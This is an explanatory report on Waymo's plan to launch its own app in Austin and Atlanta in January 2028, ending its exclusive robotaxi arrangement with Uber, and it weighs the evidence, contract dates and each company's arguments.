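# Waymo and Uber: the reported plan to end their robotaxi partnership

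## The robotaxi agreement between Waymo and Uber

On 24 July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had discussed ending its partnership with the ride-hailing company Uber. An Uber spokesperson, quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*, confirmed only that Waymo had given notice that it plans to start taking bookings through its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. These are the two cities where riders can currently get a Waymo only through Uber.

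A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver inside. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, develops self-driving sensors and software and installs them in cars made by other companies. In Austin and Atlanta, it uses the electric Jaguar I-PACE. In most of its cities, passengers book rides directly through Waymo's own app. By December 2026 it had 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis*. It was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*.

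Uber's app matches riders with drivers who have their own cars, and the company long chose to own very little. It owns no cars and does not employ its drivers, according to Axios' *Why Uber is spending big on robotaxi depots and charging infrastructure* (2026). Robotaxis complicate that model because someone other than a driver has to supply the car, wash it and charge it at night. Uber has started leasing depots and building chargers, and it has committed to buying tens of thousands of vehicles for its other robotaxi partners to equip. Uber and Waymo are partners in Austin and Atlanta but compete for riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

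Before the partnership, Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had conspired with a former Google engineer, Anthony Levandowski, to steal Waymo's self-driving technology. The companies settled for $245 million in the middle of the 2018 trial, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis coming to Austin and Atlanta next year via Uber app*. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020 and has relied on other companies' driverless cars since, according to Silicon UK's *Uber To Offer Waymo Robotaxi Rides In Austin, Atlanta*.

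### Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta

In May 2023, Waymo announced a multi-year partnership with Uber (Waymo, 2023). It would start in Phoenix with a set number of cars carrying both passengers and food. Phoenix was an easy place to try it because Waymo had sold rides there through its own app since 2020, and it continued to do so alongside the Uber service. The first Uber rides came in October, when Waymo (2023) told Uber customers in the city that an ordinary request might bring a driverless car. Uber Eats deliveries followed in April 2024, from restaurants in the suburbs of Chandler, Tempe and Mesa.

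The October announcement also listed Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles "and soon, Austin" as places where riders could use Waymo's own app. Eleven months later, Waymo agreed to offer rides in Austin through Uber instead, giving up, or at least putting off, its own launch there.

Unlike the Phoenix deal, the agreement that Uber and Waymo announced in September 2024 centered on exclusivity. Riders in Austin and Atlanta would be able to book Waymo's cars only through Uber. Uber would also manage and dispatch a dedicated fleet, which the companies expected to grow to hundreds of cars. Waymo did not extend the arrangement to its established markets, and said at the time that it had no plans to work with Uber in San Francisco or Los Angeles.

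Investors took the news as a relief for Uber, whose shares rose 6.5% that day. BNN Bloomberg's *Uber, Waymo Expand Driverless Rides to Austin, Atlanta* quoted Jefferies analysts, who wrote that investors had considered Waymo a key threat and might now see robotaxis as a source of new business for Uber. Waymo was then giving about 100,000 paid rides a week, a fifth of what it gives today. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in November 2026 that the company took partners in its early days because it lacked scale. The ride figures fit that explanation, though it is also a convenient one for a company reportedly planning to end a partnership.

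Service in Austin began on 4 March 2025. At launch, the cars covered 37 square miles, from Hyde Park through downtown to Montopolis (Uber, 2025). Atlanta followed on 24 June with 65 square miles, from downtown to Buckhead and Capitol View. By that date Uber had 100 Waymo cars on its app in Austin, according to the Atlanta launch announcement by Uber's head of autonomous mobility (Maredia, 2025). Atlanta started with several dozen cars.

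The companies kept adding cars and territory in Austin and Atlanta. But between the Atlanta launch and July 2026, Waymo opened six more markets through its own app and none through Uber, according to The Next Web's *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (2026).

### How the Phoenix pilot ended

Press reports give two dates for the end of the Phoenix pilot, about a month apart. *Waymo explores ending Uber partnership* (2026), a Reuters story carried by TimesLIVE, puts it in late June 2026. *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026) puts it in May, when the agreement expired.

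May is a better date for the end of the partnership than 29 June. Waymo said the split happened in May, and Uber said the two had simply reached the contracted end date. Neither company announced it. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed the end only on 29 June, after riders noticed that Waymos had disappeared from Uber's app. Reuters' first story that day, which CNA ran as *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix*, did not say when the partnership had ended, which is probably why 29 June was taken as the end date.

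The May 2026 date applies only to passenger rides. Food deliveries had already stopped in May 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026).

Uber described the pilot, which had just over a dozen cars, as "intentionally limited", while Waymo called it productive and cited the hundreds of thousands of trips the cars had made. Waymo returned the cars to its Phoenix fleet, where they serve its own app, a delivery contract with DoorDash and a public transit contract with Via. Uber said it would bring a different robotaxi company to the city. The contracted end date adequately explains the timing, but not why the two companies did not renew. Quartz (2026), which carried both companies' statements, reported no further reason from either.

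Phoenix had been the only city where riders could book a Waymo through either company's app. After that option ended, only the partnership's exclusive arrangement in Austin and Atlanta remained.

### One ride in Austin

Uber riders in Austin cannot request a Waymo directly, according to Uber's page for the city. They can raise their chances of getting one by turning on "Autonomous vehicles" under ride preferences in the app's settings.

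The rider then orders an ordinary trip. Uber may send a Waymo for UberX, Uber Comfort or the electric version of either, but not for larger cars, shared rides or the premium service. Uber also excludes teenagers' accounts and trips to or from the airport, according to its *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*. The pickup point and destination must both be inside the area where the robotaxis run.

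Next, Uber dispatches a car. Dispatch means deciding which car serves which rider and where empty cars go between rides. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber dispatches Waymo's cars alongside its human drivers. Waymo tells riders that requests close to an available Waymo get priority, but that it cannot promise them one every time. If no Waymo is nearby, the trip goes to a human driver.

If there is a match, the rider sees an offer on the screen before the car sets off, and can accept it or switch to a car with a human driver at no charge. Riders who accept pay Uber's fare for the type of ride they ordered, with nothing added, and Waymo tells them that they need not tip.

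Once the rider accepts, Waymo does the driving. Its software takes the Jaguar to the pickup point, and its staff monitor the car in real time and provide roadside assistance. Quartz's *Uber and Waymo bring robotaxis to another U.S. city* described this division of duties when the Atlanta service opened. The car arrives with the rider's initials on its roof dome, and the rider unlocks it from the Uber app. The rider has seven minutes to board. Riders who have reached the car can take longer to settle in if they need to, and someone from Waymo's support team may call into the cabin to ask whether they need help.

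Waymo and Uber share responsibility for helping passengers. Under the 2024 agreement, Waymo handles "certain rider support functions" and Uber handles the rest. Passengers can reach support through the Uber app or the screen in Waymo's car. A passenger who leaves a phone in a Waymo car has to contact Uber.

After the rider gets out, the Uber app asks for a rating. Uber decides where the empty car should go next, and Waymo's software drives it there. The car eventually goes to a depot for fleet management, which means cleaning, charging, repairs and storage. Uber is responsible for this work in Austin and Atlanta and does it with Avomo, a Spanish company that AV Fleet Tech's *Waymo hits 500k rides* identifies as part of the Moove Cars group. In mid-2026 Avomo had more than 200 staff looking after about 400 cars in the two cities, according to AV Fleet Tech's *Uber just quantified what an AV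 depot actually costs*. That is roughly one worker for every two cars, not counting employees of Waymo or Uber.

The agreement assigns driving to Waymo and dispatch and depots to Uber, but some tasks involve both companies. Waymo uses the cabin cameras to check, among other things, that the car is clean, but Uber has to clean it. Uber chooses where an empty car waits, but Waymo's software has to drive it there and deal with whatever it encounters on the street. When a passenger finds a dirty seat, or an empty car ends up where it should not be, each company has some reason to blame the other.

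### The contract terms

The companies have not published the contract. Its publicly known terms come from the 2024 announcement, what Uber told reporters in July 2026, and the Financial Times' reporting.

The exclusivity also bound Uber. Its spokesperson said that Waymo's move would "allow us to launch with other AV [autonomous vehicle] providers in those cities". So Uber had been unable to offer other companies' robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta, just as Waymo could not sell rides there through its own app. This had become a real disadvantage for Uber by 2026, when it had agreements with more than a dozen other developers, although most of them were years from operating at any scale.

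The contract lets Waymo enter the two cities with its own app as early as January 2028, but it does not expire until May 2028. Reports often confuse these dates. Uber expects to keep the current fleet on its platform until at least May, and it described Waymo's January launch as coming "alongside their existing deployment with Uber". After Mawakana confirmed the plan for Waymo's own app in a November 2026 interview, InsideEVs reported that Waymo would leave the partnership from January 2028, which is about four months too early according to Uber's dates. Infobae's *Waymo explica por qué dejará de usar autos de Uber en 2028* (2026), covering the same interview, reported that Waymo's own app would launch in January and that hundreds of its cars would stay on Uber until at least May.

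During those months, riders in Austin and Atlanta should be able to book Waymos on either app, as riders in Phoenix could until 2026. It is less clear which cars they will ride in. In Phoenix, Waymo set aside a small group of cars for Uber and ran the rest itself. Uber's statement about Austin and Atlanta covers only the current fleet, so Waymo might bring in a second fleet for its own customers, or the companies might agree to let the same cars take bookings from both apps. The dates also don't rule out an extension beyond May.

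Waymo and Uber have not disclosed the platform fee, the share of the fare that goes to the company whose app supplies the rider, either in the 2024 announcement or since. Uber has called the financial terms unsustainable, according to the Financial Times.

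## What was reported in July 2026 and what has been confirmed

On 24 July, the Financial Times cited unnamed people who said Waymo had privately discussed leaving Uber. The story also included Uber's confirmation that it had received a formal notice from Waymo. Later coverage often gave the two claims the same weight, although the evidence for the notice is much stronger.

### The claims one by one

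The newspaper reported that Waymo had held internal conversations about ending the partnership because its relationship with Uber had soured, citing only "people familiar with the matter". Mandayam and Rooprai of Reuters covered the story the same day but could not verify the claim or immediately reach either company. In a statement quoted by the trade publication Just Auto, Waymo neither confirmed nor denied the talks, but said it favoured a "vibrant and collaborative AV ecosystem" that offers riders a choice.

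The newspaper reported that Waymo was considering an exit, not that it had decided on one. The claim is probably true, but it is less informative than it sounds, because Waymo's contract runs out in May 2028 and its managers would be expected to discuss letting it lapse.

The claim that the companies had fallen out is better supported. The Financial Times reported that Waymo complained about dirty cars and poor routing, while Uber complained that cars became unavailable in bad weather and had driven past stopped school buses. Bloomberg reported an overlapping list of Uber's frustrations, which The Next Web summarised the next day. Reports from two newsrooms are stronger evidence than a report from one, though the same people may have spoken to both. The anonymous material also includes points in favour of each side, so it does not look like a leak from one company trying to promote its own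 position.

One anonymous source told the Financial Times that Waymo and Uber were "pursuing diverging objectives". At least on regulation, the divergence is public. The companies support different robotaxi laws, and Waymo more than doubled its federal lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026).

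The evidence for Waymo's notice is much stronger. Uber's spokesperson confirmed it to CNBC and Bloomberg on 24 July. As the recipient, Uber had first-hand knowledge of the notice and no obvious reason to invent news that was bad for its own shares. Waymo's spokesperson did not dispute it. According to Infobae, the spokesperson told CNBC that riders need "choice" and that offering them Waymo's own app was part of the company's plan to reach people everywhere.

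Mandayam and Rooprai attribute the complaint about "unsustainable financial terms" to Uber, although Waymo is the company that was reportedly thinking of leaving. Just Auto also has Uber objecting to the terms, and The Next Web lists "unsustainable economics" among Uber's grievances.

The outlook for 2028 depends on both companies, because each would have to agree to a new contract. Uber has its own reason to refuse one on the present terms, so if the partnership does end, Waymo may not be the only company that wanted it to. Because the platform fee is still secret, outsiders cannot tell whether Uber wants a larger share of each fare, more money for running the depots or something else.

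### Three possible outcomes

Headlines about the "end" of the partnership conflated three possible outcomes: Waymo's cars could stop being exclusive to Uber, riders could book them through both companies' apps, or Waymo could take its cars off Uber altogether. The second and third both require exclusivity to end, so we can't infer from its end which one will follow.

The end of exclusivity is the best supported of the three, because both companies have now confirmed the plan that would cause it. Uber said in July that Waymo's launch "would end Waymo's exclusivity", so the exclusivity might last longer if Waymo's own app were late, though nothing so far suggests a delay.

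Both apps should then run side by side for at least a few months, according to Uber, and Just Auto reports that Waymo also plans to offer direct bookings alongside Uber at first. This would follow the arrangement in Nashville, where riders can book a Waymo through its own app or through Lyft, Uber's main US competitor, and neither has exclusive rights. According to The Next Web, Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, called his company's deal with Waymo a "situationship" in November 2025 and acknowledged that Waymo had the upper hand.

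Semafor's *Uber’s $1 trillion plan for the post-driver world* (2026) reports that in May 2026, two months before the news of Waymo's notice, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, predicted that robotaxi companies would have "a mix of direct channels and indirect channels". Waymo's conduct in Nashville fits that prediction, but its conduct in Phoenix fits only partly, since the companies let their agreement there lapse.

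The direct evidence is weakest for a complete break. Unnamed people say that Waymo has discussed one, and Just Auto adds that the company has not ruled it out. This doesn't commit Waymo to anything, and a company about to negotiate a contract would probably not want to promise to stay.

The circumstances suggest a break more strongly than the direct evidence does. Waymo has not taken Uber into a new city since Atlanta, and it can afford to operate alone. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a $126 billion valuation, and according to Infobae it arranged a $5 billion loan in October. To serve its own customers in Austin and Atlanta from January 2028, Waymo will need depots to clean, charge and repair its cars. If it sets up its own, it will depend less on Uber's by the time the contract expires in May.

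The evidence suggests that exclusivity will end in January 2028 and that both the Waymo and Uber apps will then offer Waymo's cars for at least four months. A complete break after that is a serious possibility, but neither company has announced one.

Some publications kept these outcomes separate, but others did not. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo plans independent Austin and Atlanta robo-taxi entry in January 2028* put the launch in its headline and reported the discussions about an exit separately. By August, Smart Cities Dive was reporting that Waymo "is expected to end its partnership with Uber" in the two cities in 2028, "according to multiple media reports". The number of reports adds little confidence because so many of them repeated the same Financial Times story and the same statement from Uber.

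Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026) adds to the confusion over dates by describing the partnership as "originally scheduled" to run through May, which wrongly implies that Waymo has since shortened the contract.

### Why Uber's shares fell

Uber's shares fell as much as 4.9% on 24 July and closed down 4.3%, according to Mandayam and Rooprai. The stock ended below $66, its lowest close in more than a year, and was down about a fifth since the start of 2026. Alphabet's shares rose by less than 1%.

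The rides at stake are too small a share of Uber's total to explain the fall. Waymo's 4,000 cars provide a little over 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 125 per car. If the 400 or so cars in Austin and Atlanta are about as busy as the average, they provide some 50,000 rides a week, or roughly 7,000 a day. Uber was dispatching about 506,000 trips a day in New York City alone in February 2026, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Means Way Mo' Cars, According To Uber Docs* (2026).

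Investors worried about what Waymo's departure would mean for the rest of Uber's business. Uber hopes to become the app people use to book any ride, with or without a human driver. That plan depends on robotaxi companies needing Uber's customers. If Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the US, can fill its cars without Uber, it has little reason to share its fares, and other companies may follow once they are big enough. Uber would then have to compete against them for riders while still paying human drivers.

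This fear was months old by July. Transport Topics noted that Uber's shares had fallen after almost every Waymo expansion that left Uber out. Semafor reported in May that Waymo's decision to operate without Uber in Dallas and Orlando had contributed to a 25% slide in Uber's shares since October 2025. Uber had never had Waymo's cars in either city, but the July report raised the possibility that it would also lose them in cities where it did.

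Uber had tried to calm investors earlier in the year. In shareholder documents that Streetsblog NYC quoted in April, it argued that robotaxis would "expand — not shrink" the market open to it, because more cars mean lower fares and shorter waits, and noted that Austin and Atlanta were among its fastest-growing areas in the US. That growth is weak evidence of how Uber would do in 2028, since it came while every Waymo ride in those cities had to go through Uber.

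Uber's evidence from San Francisco is more relevant, because Waymo competes with Uber there. Uber told shareholders that robotaxis had increased the total number of rides in the city. This does not show how much of the growth Uber would keep, because a company can lose market share while the market grows.

Vincent Lautier, a French technology writer, thought the stock market had misread the news. In *Waymo et Uber mettent fin à leur exclusivité en 2028*, he argued that the end of exclusivity mainly frees Uber, which will be able to offer other companies' robotaxis in two cities where it previously could not. He named Tesla and Amazon's Zoox as possible partners, although both already have their own apps.

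Lautier is right that Uber gains something, but how much it gains depends on how many cars the other companies can supply. Uber plans to have 700 robotaxis online by the end of 2026 and 2,000 by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs. The 2027 figure is half the number Waymo runs today.

Smart Cities Dive reported after Uber's earnings call on 5 August that Uber plans to source up to 20,000 electric cars from Lucid and has ordered 10,000 robotaxis from Rivian, with an option on 40,000 more. The Rivians are due to enter service from 2028, so some could be ready soon after Uber becomes free to use them in Austin and Atlanta, if the self-driving systems work on schedule. Infobae reported that Uber's purchase commitments to several partners, including Rivian, apply only once their systems have proved safe without a human on board.

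A single day's trading is also hard to interpret here, because investors learned on 24 July both that exclusivity was due to end and that Waymo might leave completely. Lautier's argument applies to the first. The second was worse for Uber and much less certain, and the share price isn't enough to tell how much of the fall was due to each.

### The November confirmation

On 4 November 2026, Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, confirmed the plan in an interview with Bloomberg, saying that customers wanted a more consistent service than they could get through Uber. Until then, most public details of the notice had come from Uber. Both companies have now confirmed the January 2028 launch.

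Accounts of the interview differ on what else she confirmed. InsideEVs reported that Waymo would exit the partnership, while Ubergizmo reported that the exclusive partnership would end. EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026) described only a new way to book. These publications quote her on the uncertainty of getting a Waymo through Uber and on why Waymo needed partners in its early days, but none quotes her as saying that Waymo will withdraw its cars from Uber's app. The interview is therefore good evidence for the launch but adds very little to the case for a complete break.

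Uber replied that it would keep Waymo's cars on its platform for as long as the two companies have an agreement, according to Ubergizmo, which credits the statement to TechCrunch. The reply is friendly but commits the company to little. Uber's July statement gave a date, May 2028, while the November one leaves open whether there will be any agreement after that. Uber also has a reason to stress continuity, given how its shares have reacted to signs of a split.

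The reply shows that Uber is not publicly threatening to drop Waymo early in retaliation for the new app. Nothing changes for riders in Austin and Atlanta before January 2028.

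## Waymo's case for using its own app

Waymo says it is bringing its own app to Austin and Atlanta so that people who want a driverless car get one every time. Uber's app may send a Waymo or a car with a human driver, while Waymo's sends only Waymos. Tekedra Mawakana told Bloomberg in November that Uber's arrangement was "a little bit of a crapshoot". EconoTimes reports that she was describing riders' uncertainty over which they would get, and that Waymo had heard from customers in both cities.

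### What riders would gain

Riders in Austin who turn on Uber's robotaxi preference still depend on a Waymo being free nearby. In April 2026 Waymo had 300 cars across 130 square miles of the city, according to Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026). That is about 2.3 cars per square mile, including those that are busy or charging. Riders must also confirm the match. According to Uber's Waymo page, anyone who fails to do so gets a human driver, so a rider who answers slowly can lose the Waymo.

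A rider who just needs to get home loses very little when a human driver comes instead of a Waymo. But Waymo markets its cars as safer than human drivers. When it opened in Nashville, Waymo (2026) claimed a thirteenfold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse, based on data from more than 170 million miles. A rider who believes that figure, or who prefers to ride alone, will not see a human-driven UberX as the same product.

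A regular Waymo customer from San Francisco who visits Austin can't book a Waymo with the app they use at home. Austin and Atlanta are the only US cities where this happens. Riders there have to use Uber's app, which may not match them with a Waymo. Using the same app everywhere would be part of the consistency that Mawakana says customers want.

Waymo can also argue that it should deal with riders directly because its software drives the car and it has to answer for what happens on the road. Uber, however, takes the booking, sets the fare and asks for the rating. Mawakana said Waymo values a direct relationship with riders. With its own app, Waymo could hear complaints from riders first-hand and tell them about changes to the service. Waymo's own complaints about cleaning and routing also support this argument, since passengers are likely to blame the company whose name is on the car.

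Waymo can promise customers of its own app that any car that comes will be driverless, but it can't guarantee them a ride. They may wait a long time when few cars are nearby, and they can't get a ride at all when Waymo suspends service. Waymo had recently suspended service in five cities after its cars repeatedly drove into floodwater, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*.

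### The option Waymo declined

Uber says it offered to add a dedicated robotaxi option to its app and Waymo declined, according to InsideEVs. Ubergizmo reports that Uber told Bloomberg that leaving the option out was entirely Waymo's decision. Neither outlet reports a denial from Waymo, but both rely on Uber's word, and neither says when Uber made the offer or on what terms.

If Uber's account is right, Waymo could have fixed the inconsistency inside Uber's app. Riders who wanted a driverless car would have selected that option and either got a Waymo or learned that none was available. In that case, controlling the customer relationship is a stronger motive for the new app than the reason Mawakana gave first.

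Waymo might have had other reasons to refuse. A robotaxi option in Uber's app would not have let the visitor from San Francisco use a familiar app, which fits Waymo's public argument. With only 300 cars in Austin, the option would probably also have shown long waits next to quicker cars with human drivers. That reason doesn't help Waymo's argument much, because its own app would have the same waits if the fleet stayed the same size. Waymo's app just wouldn't show the quicker alternative, which is good for Waymo but not obviously good for the rider.

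Waymo also knew how the matching worked when it agreed to use it. Engadget's *Waymo and Uber's Austin robotaxi expansion begins today* warned riders at the March 2025 launch that they were "not guaranteed to get a Waymo", and compared the system to the one in Phoenix, where the service had already been running for more than a year.

Waymo's wish to control the customer relationship is legitimate. Any company planning to carry passengers in dozens of cities would want to know who they are and to reach them without paying a platform fee. But this is Waymo's commercial interest, and riders share it only to the extent that the service improves.

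### Why Waymo needed Uber in 2024

When the companies announced the Austin and Atlanta deal in September 2024, Waymo was operating in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It could already run its own app in Austin. According to Waymo (2024), its employees were taking driverless rides there, and it was about to admit a limited number of early riders through the app before moving the service to Uber the next year.

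Waymo lacked a large customer base, which Uber already had. An app that is new to a city has few users there, and an expensive car earns nothing while it waits for a booking. Waymo (2023) cited the "massive scale" of Uber's networks when it announced the Phoenix partnership, and Mawakana gave much the same reason in November 2026. Uber also took on the cleaning, repairs and depots, so Waymo could enter two cities without setting up those operations itself.

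Waymo has since built its own customer base. In February 2026, Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* reported more than 400,000 weekly rides in six metropolitan areas. By late October, the company was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*.

| Date | Rides a week | US metropolitan areas served | Areas with Waymo's own app |
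|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | More than 100,000 | 3 | 3 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 | 6 | 4 |
| October 2026 | More than 500,000 | 15 | 13 |

The table counts only areas where the public can ride, not places where Waymo is testing or has announced plans. Other counts differ, mostly because of their dates. On 2 September, Waymo began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It opened in a 15th city later that month. The investment research firm Sacra still gave 14 for 4 November, which looks like the early September count. InsideEVs gives both 15 and "over two dozen" in the same article. The larger number probably includes cities where Waymo plans to open.

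Of the 15 areas, only Austin and Atlanta depend on Uber. The remaining total of 13 fits an earlier count by CNBC, cited by Infobae, of nine markets outside the exclusive deal, plus the four Waymo added in September.

Waymo has opened ten cities with its own app since it last launched one with Uber. Austin and Atlanta should be easier than most of those, because by January 2028 Uber will have been introducing local riders to Waymo's cars for more than two and a half years.

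### Who is paying for the expansion

Waymo raised $16 billion in the February funding round at a valuation of $126 billion, more than twice its valuation in October 2024. Most of the money apparently came from its parent, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's share at $13 billion, though Waymo confirmed only that Alphabet had taken part.

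In October Waymo borrowed for the first time, taking a $5 billion loan from lenders led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street, according to Jayaprakash, in *Alphabet's Waymo secures $5 billion term loan to accelerate expansion*. The interest rate is reportedly 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. That margin alone would cost Waymo about $260 million a year, almost all of its annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which Sacra puts at $284 million.

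Waymo can afford to go without Uber because Alphabet and other investors are willing to fund it. Alphabet's accounts don't show that the robotaxi business can pay for itself. They report Waymo's results as part of Other Bets, which combines several of Alphabet's smaller businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Other Bets had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier (Infobae, *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo*, 2026). Other Bets lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue (Hong, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026).

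Both figures cover all of Other Bets, which also earns money from internet services, so Infobae's later article on the Uber partnership was wrong to report the whole $372 million as Waymo's revenue. Sacra's figures for the end of 2025 imply about $12 a ride. At that rate, 500,000 rides a week would bring in roughly $80 million a quarter, or about a fifth of the division's revenue.

In 2024, CBS News reported that Waymo was believed to be responsible for most of the $2.15 billion that Alphabet's Other Bets division had lost in the first half of that year. The division now loses nearly as much in a single quarter. Waymo has expanded a great deal since then, so it probably accounts for much of the increase, but Alphabet doesn't report Waymo's losses separately.

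### The target of a million rides

"It is imperative that we scale," Mawakana said in an October 2025 interview reported in TechCrunch's *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely* (2025). She said to expect a million trips a week by the end of 2026. A year after the interview, Waymo still had that target and was providing just over half that many trips a week.

Waymo will almost certainly miss its year-end target for weekly rides. Its published figures show an increase of about 100,000 between February and October, and it would need to add almost 500,000 more in the last two months of the year. Those figures are minimums, so actual growth may have been somewhat faster, but it still looks slow compared with 2025, when weekly rides rose from about 200,000 to 450,000 by Sacra's count. The number of areas Waymo serves more than doubled between February and October, but weekly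 rides didn't come close to doubling.

Waymo is far short of its target, which is a reason to stay with Uber if it lacks riders rather than cars. Its 4,000 cars average about 18 rides a day each, and at that rate a million weekly rides would take about 8,000 cars. If the existing cars are already busy for most of the day, more bookings through Uber would add few rides. But the averages may hide quiet hours or quiet cities, where extra customers would still help.

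### Nashville as a model

Waymo's arrangement with Lyft in Nashville lets it serve Lyft's customers while keeping its own app. Lyft (2025) announced that riders would first book through Waymo's app and could use Lyft's later in 2026. When Waymo opened there in April, it said the two apps gave riders "more choice". Lyft bookings began on 9 September, according to Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026).

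In Nashville, Waymo's app and Lyft's draw on the same cars. Jeremy Bird, a Lyft executive, told Axios that dispatch between the apps depends on factors including location, distance and the number of cars available. Sharing the fleet should leave fewer cars idle, because a car with no booking on Waymo's app can take a Lyft passenger. Waymo also ran on two apps in Phoenix, though it had set aside a small group of cars there for Uber. The Next Web overlooked this when it called Nashville the first city where Waymo runs on two apps at once.

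Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive manages the fleet, whichever app the booking comes from. Lyft bought Flexdrive in 2020 to supply rental cars to its drivers. In Nashville, Flexdrive charges, cleans and maintains the cars, and a new 80,000-square-foot depot is planned for hundreds of Waymos, with more than 70 full-time jobs. Bird said Lyft would hold itself most accountable for keeping utilisation high, meaning the share of a car's available hours in which it is serving a rider, "regardless of what app it's on".

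Lyft's customers still face the uncertainty that Mawakana criticised. They choose a type of ride, such as Standard or Wait and Save, and may get a Waymo at no extra charge. Waymo evidently accepts this on a partner's app as long as riders who want a Waymo every time can use its own app. This is consistent with her argument and suggests that Waymo's main objection in Austin and Atlanta is to having no app of its own there.

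Nashville is the closest existing model for Austin and Atlanta from January 2028, but Waymo's app will arrive second in those two cities. In Nashville, Waymo's app had about five months to attract customers before Lyft's joined, while in Austin Uber will have had the market to itself for almost three years. Uber is also a much stronger competitor than Lyft, so it has more to lose by helping Waymo's app succeed.

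Depots may be harder to share than riders. Flexdrive looks after cars for both apps in Nashville, but Uber has not said whether it would clean and charge cars that Waymo dispatches to its own customers. If Uber refuses, Waymo could try to hire Avomo, which already works with Uber in the two cities. Axios lists Avomo, Avis and Moove among the fleet managers Waymo uses elsewhere.

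## Uber's case for keeping robotaxis and drivers on one platform

Uber thinks riders are better served when robotaxis and human drivers using their own cars take bookings through the same app. It calls such a platform a hybrid network and made the case for it in *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), a white paper it released a few months before Waymo's notice became public.

The white paper is part of a lobbying effort. Harry Hartfield, who directs Uber's policy on autonomous vehicles, said in Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* that Uber would not get robotaxis into Chicago, Boston or New York without engaging on "the tough issues". That may be why Uber concedes in the paper that robotaxis could leave many drivers with less work, that empty ones could clog city centres, and that they haven't yet made rides cheaper.

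### Peaks, storms and blackouts

Demand for rides jumps when a concert ends or the bars close. Uber's drivers can come online when there is money to be made and go home afterward. Uber argues that a company with only robotaxis has to own enough cars for its busiest hour and leave many of them idle the rest of the time. Uber doesn't mention that such a company could instead make riders wait or charge them more.

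Uber has some evidence that its drivers can handle a surge in demand. During the 2026 World Cup, more than 8 million tourists took Uber rides in the host cities, and the company reported in its *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026) that service stayed reliable. But Uber doesn't always have enough drivers. In the following quarter, its ride business grew one to two percentage points less than Khosrowshahi, its chief executive, had expected. *Uber Quartalszahlen* (2026) attributes this partly to a shortage of drivers in countries such as Brazil, India and Canada, where fuel was expensive and other employers were competing for workers.

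Robotaxis can also stop working all at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in the street and blocked intersections, according to FOX 4's *Waymo launches driverless taxis in Dallas*. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city leaders later questioned the company about it. Uber cites that failure and a similar one in Wuhan, China, as reasons to keep drivers available.

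San Francisco had the human drivers a city needs on nights like that, and anyone stranded by Waymo could open Uber's app instead. Putting both kinds of car in one app would have saved riders the trouble of switching, but it wouldn't have helped clear the intersections. Most of what Uber writes about reliability supports having human drivers in a city, and they can work there without sharing an app with Waymo.

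Uber could reply that drivers need enough work on ordinary days to still be available when a storm hits, and that some will quit if robotaxis take the steady trips. This is a serious worry, but a hybrid network also takes trips from drivers, because Uber sends Waymos to riders who would otherwise get a human driver. Uber's answer is that a hybrid network may need fewer robotaxis in total, which would leave more of the work for people.

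### The example of Oakland

Uber serves 8,000 US cities where it expects robotaxis to be unworkable for the foreseeable future. It warns that market forces will concentrate robotaxis in wealthy urban centres, as taxis once clustered downtown and at airports. It cites the Bay Area, where robotaxis have spread into some of San Francisco's richest neighbourhoods but not to Oakland, across the bay.

Oakland shows that robotaxis don't yet go everywhere, but not that a shared platform would send them to the places they don't serve. Uber writes that some choices about where robotaxis operate "reflect technical constraints", while others are business decisions meant to keep the cars busy. More customers from Uber's app might change the business decisions, but they won't remove the technical constraints.

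It is also unclear how much of Waymo's absence from Oakland is by choice. Electrek's *Uber turns on Waymo as it pours $10B+ into owning robotaxi alternatives* reported that Waymo already had regulatory permission for Oakland, but that, to Electrek's knowledge, it was trying to expand across the whole Bay Area and was still seeking approvals.

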